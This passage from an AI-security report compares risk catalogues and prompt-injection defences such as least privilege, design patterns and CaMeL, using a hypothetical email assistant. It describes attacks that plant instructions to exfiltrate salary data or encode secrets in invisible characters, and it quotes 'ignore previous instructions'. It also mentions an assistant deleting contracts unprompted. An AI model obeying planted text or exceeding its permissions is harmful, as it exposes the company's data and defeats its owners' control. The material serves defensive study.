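The sequence is useful to a defender because blocking one step is enough to stop the attack. For instance, the company may be able to keep System B from opening the salary table or from writing to unknown addresses. MITRE (2026) applied this idea to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, by mapping attack patterns to ATLAS and looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

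Two other MITRE techniques fit System B closely. In *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, attackers who can use an agent on the victim's system search its connected sources, such as email, for passwords and other credentials. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the deletion of files through an agent's tools. The analyst could use it to classify the loss of the customer files but not the contracts, because its definition assumes that an adversary invokes the tool.

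Both descriptions appear in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, which links attacks to countermeasures through the files, accounts and other objects they affect. D3FEND has no such links yet for these two techniques, only an invitation to contribute some.

ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. These totals are out of date. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced a move to monthly releases and credited one joint project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, some of which the 2025 totals may already include. Sixteen companies contributed to that project, including JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Siemens.

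Since version 5.0.0, each technique also has a *maturity*, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and higher grades need stronger evidence. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. Maturity partly supplies the information about likelihood that NIST's taxonomy lacks. However, a mid-sized company cannot work out how often to expect an attack from evidence that it has worked somewhere, and a technique may be rated merely feasible because nobody has reported the victims.

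NIST leaves conventional attacks on the platform to "traditional" taxonomies. Many security teams already use one of these, ATT&CK, which is MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer systems and would cover the stolen administrator's password. ATT&CK is also starting to overlap with the AI catalogues. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists version 20, from 13 October 2026, which added techniques that target or use AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

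OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists, starts instead from weaknesses in an application, regardless of who or what triggers them. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* begins with prompt injection and includes two entries with no counterpart in NIST's taxonomy. *Misinformation* covers false output that people rely on, including output the model invented. *Excessive agency* covers harmful actions a system can take because it has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires.

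Excessive agency is the closest match so far for the deleted contracts. If tidying a folder only requires moving files, System B should not have been able to delete any, whether the attempt resulted from an attacker, an ambiguous request or an error. OWASP's example is a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but can also send them. A second OWASP list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, adds entries specific to agents, such as corrupted memory, misuse of an agent's identity and privileges, errors that spread from one agent to the next, and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended function. Both lists are short and ranked, so they give a team some idea of what to look at first. The rankings are for applications in general, though, and a company whose assistant can access the payroll may have good reason to change them.

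### Catalogues for decisions and controls

Vassilev and colleagues take their concept of risk from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide first published in 2023. The framework treats security as one characteristic of a trustworthy system, alongside others such as reliability, safety and fairness, so it also covers failures that don't involve an attacker. Its 2024 profile for generative AI uses "confabulation" for confident false statements like the invented delivery date.

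The framework doesn't set a risk tolerance either. It asks each organisation to set and document its own, and groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For System B, somebody in the company would have to state what the assistant is for, who could lose from its errors and which losses are unacceptable, and then decide whether it may send mail unsupervised. The company may reasonably want more than a procedure, but no outside body knows how much a leaked salary table would harm it. NIST describes the framework's accompanying playbook as a collection of suggestions from which organisations can borrow as many or as few as apply to them. According to AlgeriaTech, NIST released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for a further profile, on critical infrastructure.

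A second NIST document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), starts from cybersecurity instead. It adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that a security programme should achieve, to organisations that build AI, use it or face attackers who use it. It describes three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. System A belongs in the first two, because phishers try to fool it and the company uses it against phishing.

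The third area is almost entirely outside the taxonomy. A criminal who uses a language model to write flawless phishing emails to the company's staff does not attack any of the company's models, and if the model he uses has no restrictions, he does not need to attack that one either.

The profile is not final. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, asked for comments by 30 January 2026, and held three online working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

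Of NIST's projects, COSAiS gives teams the most detailed guidance on what to do, but it is also the least complete. It adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, through *overlays*. An overlay fits the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, changing their wording or adding advice. Many organisations already use the catalogue, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that AI systems can share this foundation because their security is tied to that of the infrastructure they run on.

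NIST (2026) set out the method in an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI. NIST matches the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to controls. It notes which controls an organisation should already have if it follows NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It then tailors the selected controls, including some from the baseline, to the use case. Each entry will include the stage of the model's life at which the control applies, the assumptions behind it, advice on implementing it and the identifiers of the relevant attacks.

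The outline's worked example is AC-06, *least privilege*, the rule that everyone should have only the access their job requires. For a predictive model, the organisation works out the minimum access rights for its users and services, and also for its models and the automated pipelines that feed them. One of the two workflows NIST has in mind is screening job applications. It resembles System A because outsiders write the input and have an interest in the result.

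The outline's list of further candidates shows how much SP 800-53 already contains. It has a control for differential privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single record, and another for automatic voltage regulation, which NIST may have included with energy-latency attacks in mind.

System B will have to wait for NIST's overlays. NIST planned five volumes, with generative AI in the third and agents in the last, and hoped to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. Drafts of the first two were due by the end of June 2026. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 but lists nothing newer than the January outline except the change of name.

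The European counterpart is ETSI EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Its thirteen principles follow a system's life from design to disposal, and it assigns duties to particular roles, such as the developer and the organisation that operates the system. It explicitly includes the infrastructure that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. It also covers the end of a system's life, which is easy to forget in a list of attacks. For example, if the company changes providers, somebody has to make sure that the old provider does not keep copies of the company's mail.

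### Ten risks to System B

The table lists ten things that could go wrong with System B. For each one, it gives a catalogue that names the risk and a source for a control. The last column includes a catalogue only if its stated scope or definitions exclude all or part of the risk. The codes in the third column are from SP 800-53.

| Risk to System B | Named in | Control in | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
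| A stranger's email makes it send out the salary table | NIST's taxonomy (.039), ATLAS (AML.T0086) | SP 800-53: prevent exfiltration, SC-07(10) | – |
| A stranger's email makes it delete customer files | ATLAS (AML.T0101) | SP 800-53: least privilege, AC-06 | NIST's taxonomy, for the loss of the files |
| An intruder in an employee's account has it search old mail for passwords | ATLAS (AML.T0098) | SP 800-53: least privilege, AC-06 | NIST's taxonomy, for the takeover of the account |
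| A thief with an administrator's password rewrites its standing instructions | ATT&CK | SP 800-53: access restrictions for change, CM-05 | NIST's taxonomy |
| The provider's model contains a backdoor | NIST's taxonomy (.051) | SP 800-53: provenance, SR-04 | – |
| An email gives it an endless task, and other users wait | NIST's taxonomy (.015) | SP 800-53: denial-of-service monitoring, SC-05(03) | – |
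| An employee gets round its restrictions and has it write scam emails | NIST's taxonomy (.018) | NIST AI 800-1, a draft for the provider | – |
| It invents a delivery date without any attack | OWASP (misinformation), AI Risk Management Framework (confabulation) | OWASP: checks by people | NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, ATT&CK |
| It deletes contracts while tidying a folder | OWASP (excessive agency) | SP 800-53: least privilege, AC-06 | NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, ATT&CK |
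| A former provider keeps copies of the mail it processed | ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI EN 304 223: disposal of data and models | NIST's taxonomy |

Three rows have different causes (a stranger, an intruder and System B's own error) but the same control, least privilege. If System B has no right to delete files, it cannot delete the contracts, whatever the cause. This is probably the best reason to work from controls as well as from attacks, since a team that had never thought of the unprompted deletion could still have prevented it.

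The control in the first row is much harder to apply. MITRE points out that the data leaves as part of a seemingly legitimate action. System B is meant to send messages, so anything that blocks exfiltration has to distinguish the email with the salary table from the hundreds of ordinary replies System B sends in the same week. SP 800-53 has a control with the right purpose, but its entry in the table isn't evidence that anyone knows how to make it work for an email assistant, and NIST's outline applies it only to predictive AI.

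Ranking the risks by how many catalogues include them would be a mistake, because the catalogues are not independent. Marissa Dotter of MITRE co-wrote both the announcement of ATLAS's expansion and the Cyber AI Profile, and the overlays take their attacks from Vassilev and colleagues. Agreement between such documents may reflect a single judgement. Three of the catalogues also leave out the two risks without an attacker because of how those catalogues define their subject, so the omission is not evidence of how often assistants make things up or delete the wrong file.

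### Whether the narrow scope is a fault

These omissions are arguably reasonable, because a taxonomy can limit its scope. If Vassilev and colleagues had included every way to break into a server, they would have repeated ATT&CK, and their version would have been out of date within months. A recommended risk tolerance would have been wrong for most readers, because the same prompt injection does little harm in an assistant that summarises public web pages but is disastrous in one that can access payroll.

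The overlays are evidence that a narrow taxonomy can be useful to others. NIST's writers could use the existing identifiers and concentrate on controls. If the taxonomy had mixed attacks, accidents and acceptable losses in one list, the writers would have had to separate them first.

In the final part of their discussion, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that managing the security of AI systems will require combining defences from adversarial machine learning (AML) with established practice for secure software. They describe AML as neither a full nor a partial solution for achieving any other desirable characteristic of an AI system, such as safety. Elsewhere they cite studies of real vulnerabilities that suggest looking at everything an attacker could reach, including software, networks and storage as well as data and models.

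This is a good answer for platform attacks, because security teams already know ATT&CK and the taxonomy refers readers to it. It is a fair answer for risk tolerance, which a company has to decide for itself, with the AI Risk Management Framework as a procedure for doing so. NIST left agents out more because of timing than by design, and the successor's new index suggests that NIST sees it that way too.

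Separate catalogues work less well when an attack crosses from one into another. Suppose an intruder breaks into the company's file server, changes nothing that anyone would notice, and leaves a document with instructions for System B. ATT&CK covers the break-in, while NIST's taxonomy starts with an attacker who already controls a document and covers what follows. An analyst who knows only one of the two will see half the attack and may close the case after repairing that half. ATLAS is better suited to such a case because it records a sequence of steps, which is a practical reason to use it alongside NIST's identifiers.

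The deleted contracts are the hardest case for the defence. The deletion falls outside AML because nobody attacked the model, and it fits poorly into conventional cybersecurity because System B used access that the company had given it. Vassilev and colleagues call it critical to find out whether AI security involves considerations that belong to neither field, but they do not name any. OWASP's "excessive agency" category comes close, but it describes the weakness that made the deletion possible, not the deletion itself, so a team that counts incidents would still need a separate category.

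Documents based on the taxonomy can also inherit its deliberate omissions, even when they have no reason to leave those risks out. The overlays start from the taxonomy's attacks and match controls to them. A risk that is not an attack therefore gets a control only if an existing one, such as least privilege, happens to cover it, or if someone adds one by hand. NIST asked reviewers of the January outline to point out gaps, including controls that SP 800-53 lacks. An obvious gap to raise for the volume on agents would be an assistant that deletes files unprompted.

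## Choosing which attackers to plan for

The company now has a long list of things that could go wrong with Systems A and B, but only enough money to deal with some of them. To rank them, its security team has to decide what kind of attacker to expect. Academic researchers and practitioners have mostly given different answers.

### Worst-case and cost-driven attackers

Many adversarial machine learning papers assume a white-box attacker with unlimited patience, while security teams usually think about attackers who want money and have several ways to get it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to bring researchers and security teams together. The title refers to gradient-based attacks like the one Biggio and colleagues used on PDF detectors.

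The worst-case attacker is useful for testing a defence. Suppose System A's developers add a filter for altered logos. A tester who knows how the filter works can find out whether it stops altered logos or only works while phishers don't know about it. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers said it is reasonable to assume that attackers can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on their not knowing what the defender does. The worst-case attacker is nearly useless for setting priorities, because he can break almost anything and every item on the list looks urgent.

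Apruzzese and colleagues instead set priorities by cost. The company's security team first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with the money, time and other resources he would spend. It combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, then compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. The attacker's gain and the company's damage need separate estimates because they can differ a lot. If a ransomware victim refuses to pay, the attacker earns nothing, but the victim still has to rebuild its systems.

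The method might give the results below for five attacks on the company. The ratings are rough guesses, like those a team could make in an afternoon.

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Gain | Likelihood | Damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the logo on a fake bank page (System A) | Minutes | Passwords | High | Medium | Spend money |
| Steal System A's weights and calculate the best disguise | A break-in and an expert | Passwords | Low | Medium | Leave for now |
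| Plant the green-leaf backdoor through a dozen stolen accounts (System A) | High | Later pages pass | Low | High | Cheap control only |
| Find out whether a page is in System A's training data | Some queries | Very little | Low | Low | Ignore |
| Email System B instructions to send out the salary table | Minutes | Salaries | Uncertain | High | Spend money |

The green leaf gets a low likelihood because a phisher who controls a dozen employees' accounts already has most of what phishers want. Having an analyst check reports may still be worthwhile because it costs little.

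### What attackers have done so far

Guesses about attackers' costs need checking against what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues ran the phishing-detector study in NIST's taxonomy. The detector gave uncertain scores to 9,174 pages in July 2022, and the researchers looked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that a phisher might have altered to fool it. That proportion, about 2%, applies only to pages with uncertain scores. It leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed, which would include the best-disguised phishing pages.

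The tricks were cheap. Phishers had changed the look of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Masking appeared on only 3. Sixteen pages simply left out the company's name. Apruzzese and colleagues can't prove that nobody calculated anything, because a finished page doesn't reveal how its maker arrived at it. They see little reason for a phisher to bother when a blurred logo works. (NIST's account is not a second opinion, since Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both documents.)

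A phishing contest in 2021 gives some idea of how many queries and how much time more skilled attackers need. Contestants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, and tried to get each one past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with all ten pages. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, the last day. The person in third place worked alone and used 608 queries, but finished by day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably because it automated the work.

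Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it uses. The winners' attack used the fewest, although it may well have taken the most labour. A limit on queries would have hindered the fourth team but hardly affected the others.

Attackers may also have to get past other obstacles before they reach a model. Facebook's spam defences first check whether a program is doing the posting, then whether the account has a right to post, and then whether it behaves like a spammer's. Models that judge the content come last. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him, so he has to try many disguises.

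Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 adversarial machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% tested on images, but just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% didn't mention costs. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be correct on its own terms. A security team would still be wrong to judge how often an attack happens by the number of papers about it.

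Large payoffs attract many attackers. NIST cites ID.me, whose face recognition several US states used to check people who claimed unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, or over 400 a day. People wore masks, held up photos or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. The figure is the company's own and counts attempts, not successes. But according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man did get fake driver's licences past ID.me in 2022, using various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

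### Instructions planted for language models

All of these cases involve classifiers. To fool an assistant like System B, an attacker can start by planting a sentence where the assistant will read it, and people have begun planting many such sentences.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they had 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387.

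Few of the instructions found in Common Crawl were the kind the company fears. Site operators had planted about 80% of them, and the usual targets were programs that copy web content. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions, while 157 contained commands, some destructive, such as one to delete a database table. The methods were as simple as the phishers', with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions.

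These attacks also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise web pages. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed instructions in it up to 8% of the time. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. But a stranger can easily send many emails. If each had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a stranger who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

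The table still lists the salary email's likelihood as "uncertain" because a web archive contains no private email, and an attacker seeking this company's salary data would write by private email. A search for known phrases also misses new wording. The count covers planted text, so it doesn't measure losses.

Indirect prompt injection is probably becoming more common. Google scanned Common Crawl and, according to SecurityWeek, found a mixture of pranks, search-engine promotion, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns,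 but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once, so a company that rates the threat today should expect to rate it again.

### The argument against hardening the model

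If phishers do try to fool System A, one response is to make the model harder to fool, usually by adding altered examples with correct labels to the training data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't start with this kind of hardening. It can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

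Raff and colleagues give a simple test of whether this is worthwhile. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through hardening and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the hardened model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, hardening breaks even when

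z = A × p

With a 95% accurate model and attacks in 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If D is the extra training cost per prediction, hardening pays only when the cost c of an error satisfies

c > D / (A × p − z)

and if z is larger than A × p, hardening never pays. Raff and colleagues admit that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank that wrongly approves a loan can often recover the money from an honest customer, but not from a fraudster who has already moved it abroad.

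They then rate the main types of attack by their own judgement. They consider evasion by attackers with partial or little knowledge "realistic", and theft of models and training data "solvable", mainly with differential privacy. They consider white-box attacks "impractical", because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record.

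They call other poisoning "unrealistic" and put its probability at about zero. That estimate seems too low for System A, which retrains every month on reports that anyone with an employee's account can submit.

Raff and colleagues first look for cheaper measures outside the model when an attack is realistic. A company can require registration before anyone may query the model, add hand-written rules, or replace the model often enough that a method of fooling it soon stops working. One of their examples is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, in which criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face recognition and obtained $77 million. Requiring people to register in person and then sign invoices with a cryptographic key would have made the deepfakes much less useful.

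Raff and colleagues make an exception for Cylance, an antivirus product. Researchers reverse-engineered it and found strings of text that made malicious files look harmless. The detector had to be installed on customers' computers, where anyone could study it, so Raff and colleagues see hardening as one of the few workable answers. They also recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to other companies take hardening seriously.

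The argument's weak point is p, because a team can only estimate it from past attacks, and much of an attack's cost has been skilled labour. The phishing contest took individual experts days or weeks. If software can do that work, an attack that has never appeared in a company's logs could become common before the next budget. Raff and colleagues accept that a similar shift can happen more slowly. If a company improves everything except the model's resistance, attacks on the model eventually become the easiest ones, so they want hardening to be in the company's long-term plan at a minimum.

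But automation also makes simple attacks cheaper, and a phisher can use a program to blur a thousand logos without calculating anything. In an exchange reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the main expense was building a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to block, rather than calculating the disguise. This was a good reason to expect few attacks with calculated disguises in 2022, but it is weaker now if a program can also do the engineering. A team can reasonably use past attacks to set this year's budget, as long as it also works out how many attacks would change its decision.

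### An expected-loss calculation for System A

Suppose System A checks a million pages a year. Employees open 20 phishing pages that someone has altered to get past it, and all 20 succeed. Each costs the company $2,000 on average, because most visits do no harm and a few are expensive. These figures, and all the others in this example, are illustrative. The company has two options:

- **Delayed release.** The network holds any page from an unfamiliar address that scores just below the blocking threshold. A few hours later somebody may have reported it, and the company's blocklist will catch it. This costs $12,000 a year in waiting and staff time, and stops half of the altered pages.
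- **A hardened model.** This stops 80% of the altered pages. It costs $60,000 a year in extra training and staff, and lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. That means 1,000 more errors a year on ordinary pages, at $30 each, for a total cost of $90,000.

The yearly cost of each choice is

cost of the control + number of attacks × $2,000 × share that still succeeds

| | 20 attacks a year | 200 attacks a year |
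|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Delayed release | $12,000 + $20,000 = **$32,000** | $12,000 + $200,000 = $212,000 |
| Hardened model | $90,000 + $8,000 = $98,000 | $90,000 + $80,000 = $170,000 |
| Both | $102,000 + $4,000 = $106,000 | $102,000 + $40,000 = **$142,000** |

At 20 attacks a year, delayed release alone is the cheapest option. The hardened model costs more than doing nothing, because it prevents $32,000 of phishing losses but causes $30,000 of new errors, and the remaining $2,000 doesn't cover the training. At 200 attacks, the company should buy both. Buying both becomes the cheapest option at about 113 attacks a year. With fewer than 12, delayed release costs more than it saves.

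The table applies if phishers attack more often but no more cleverly. Delayed release catches only pages with suspicious scores, and the contestants in 2021 got all ten pages below a score of 0.1 on all seven detectors. If phishers learned to do the same, and delayed release stopped only 10% of altered pages instead of half, its total cost at 200 attacks would be $372,000. The hardened model alone would then be cheapest, at $170,000, if it still stopped 80% of altered pages, but cleverer phishers might lower that rate too.

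Average loss can also be a poor guide for a small company. If a criminal could empty its bank account with one stolen password, the company may sensibly pay more for protection than the expected loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

The company has to count attacks to notice that they are approaching 113 a year. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to put an upper limit on p. If analysts check n random pages and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This works well when attacks are common. But at 20 attacks in a million pages, the analysts would have to check about 150,000 pages without finding one to show that the rate was no higher than that. Checking pages with uncertain scores would find more attacks per hour, as it did for the phishing company's analysts, but would miss those that System A let through with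 high confidence.

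## Controlling what a model may obey, do and reveal

The salary email works only if System B treats a stranger's sentence as an instruction and can both open the salary table and send it out. In ordinary software, programmers address the first problem by keeping outside data from being run as commands, and administrators address the second by giving each program only the rights it needs. File permissions control who may read the company's documents, but they help less once somebody has trained a model on those documents.

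### Why a prompt has no safe place for data

The faulty payroll page might paste a visitor's text into this command in SQL, the language of most databases:

```
SELECT salary FROM staff WHERE name = '[what the visitor typed]'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every salary. This is *SQL injection*. To prevent it, the programmer uses a *parameterised query*, which has a placeholder where the visitor's text would go:

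```
SELECT salary FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command from this line alone. It treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to compare with the names in the table, so the same attack now only searches for a name that no employee has. The programmer doesn't need to recognise attacks, because no text in the name field can change the command.

System B's prompt is like the unsafe version because it combines instructions and emails in one text. Developers can put tags around the email, but the tags are also text. A language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Tagging the email or training the model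 to prioritize the company's instructions makes it less likely to obey the stranger, but neither measure guarantees that it won't.

David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because many people who know web security assume the two have similar solutions. A team that believes this may buy a filter and think the problem is solved. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may not belong in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

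He also worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself with language models, which companies are now adding to most kinds of software. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

The comparison with SQL injection is still right about the cause. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he chose the name "prompt injection" because developers were making the same mistake as with SQL, mixing trusted and untrusted text. Vassilev and colleagues' parallel is compatible with the NCSC's warning, because two flaws can share a cause but need different remedies.

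Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a benchmark that hides instructions in the material agents read. With no defence outside the model, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 runs with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the last result does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark may lack stronger attacks, and a large competition in which people adapted their attacks found some that worked on every frontier model tested.

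### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The stranger who sends the salary email has no access to the payroll, but System B does, because it runs under the employee's account. The file server confirms that this account may open the salary table and sends the table to System B. The salaries leave the company even though every permission check is correct.

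The usual fix in ordinary software is to pass along the requester's identity, so that the server checks the requester's rights instead of the deputy's. This is difficult in System B because the employee's request and the stranger's email are in the same prompt, and the program can't reliably determine which one led the model to request the salary table. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to limit the tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

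Least privilege, such as keeping the payroll folder out of System B's search, is the obvious first step. However, fixed rights have to cover the most demanding task System B performs, so they are too broad for most other tasks. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. System B would then have only a stranger's rights while reading a stranger's email. The rule is easy to understand, but it would prevent System B from answering a customer's question with figures from the company's files.

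Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility. Applied to System B, the patterns would work like this:

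| Pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but System B could not read mail either |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any mail | Change the content of a message and sometimes its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document sorted wrongly |
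| Dual LLM | A planning model uses the tools. A reading model without tools reads the mail, and the planning model never sees its answers | Change those answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, which then runs on the mail | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Almost anything, because this pattern is for attacks in the user's own prompt |

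Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an email and calendar assistant much like System B. They expect that a fixed plan would limit its usefulness only slightly, because mail from outsiders should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. The plan does need some flexibility, because an employee who asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators about her holiday doesn't specify how many messages to send or to whom.

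None of the designs considered for this assistant fully protects the content of a message. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant encode confidential information in its reply using invisible characters. Even an employee who checks every message before it goes out could miss this.

### How CaMeL limits the damage

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on the data. Suppose an employee tells System B, "Send Dana the document she asks for in her last email." Dana is a customer, and an intruder in her mailbox has added hidden text to that email. The text names the salary table as the document and gives the intruder's address. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

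1. The planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
email   = get_last_email("Dana")
title   = ask_reading_model("Which document does she want?", email)
address = ask_reading_model("Where should it go?", email)
file    = find_file(title)
send_email(address, file)
```

2. The reading model receives the email and answers the two questions. The hidden text fools it, so it answers "salary table" and gives the intruder's address. It has no tools, so it can't do anything else.

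3. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. It attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The title and the address get labels showing that they came from the email, while the salary table's label allows only payroll staff to read it.

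4. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which says that a recipient must be allowed to read whatever the message contains. The intruder is not, so the interpreter blocks the message.

Without the check in step 4, System B would have sent the salary table to the intruder while following the employee's plan exactly. Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, acknowledges that Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in it. Least privilege would have stopped the attack one line earlier, because `find_file` could not have returned a file that System B had no right to open.

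CaMeL does part of what a parameterised query does, but outside the model. The program is complete before any outside text arrives, and the text can only fill in values. Those values may still be wrong. If Dana is allowed to read both the current delivery schedule and last year's, the intruder can get System B to send her last year's, and no label will show the mistake. If the employee asks System B to write Dana a reply, a fooled reading model could also include a false delivery date.

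A good way to test such limits is to assume that the attacker has already fooled the model. The experiments in *Bounded Agents* (2026) do this by inserting the malicious tool call directly, rather than trying to trick a model into making it. The outcome then depends mainly on the limits, so a team doesn't have to repeat the test just because a new model is harder to fool.

### The cost in completed tasks

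Schmidt Sciences, which helped fund CaMeL, says in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that CaMeL blocked all known prompt injection attacks and could still do most of its intended tasks. Later tests broadly confirm its security but found it less useful than the article suggests.

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel, along with attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a rival defence and compares it with CaMeL. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

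Peters-Gill and colleagues had less reason to make CaMeL look bad, because one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped create it. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. In their version of AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

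They ran all these tests with the security policies switched off, so the check in step 4 did not take place. System B would need that check to protect the salary table. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halves the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. The figure of 13.4 points is therefore probably too optimistic for an assistant with access to confidential files, even with a strong model.

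Most failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues occurred because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens an email and finds a reference to a second document can look for that document. CaMeL can do so only if the planning model included that step in the program. In several other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the program continued as if the data were correct. System B would also fail if an employee told it to "do whatever this email asks", since the plan would have to come from the email.

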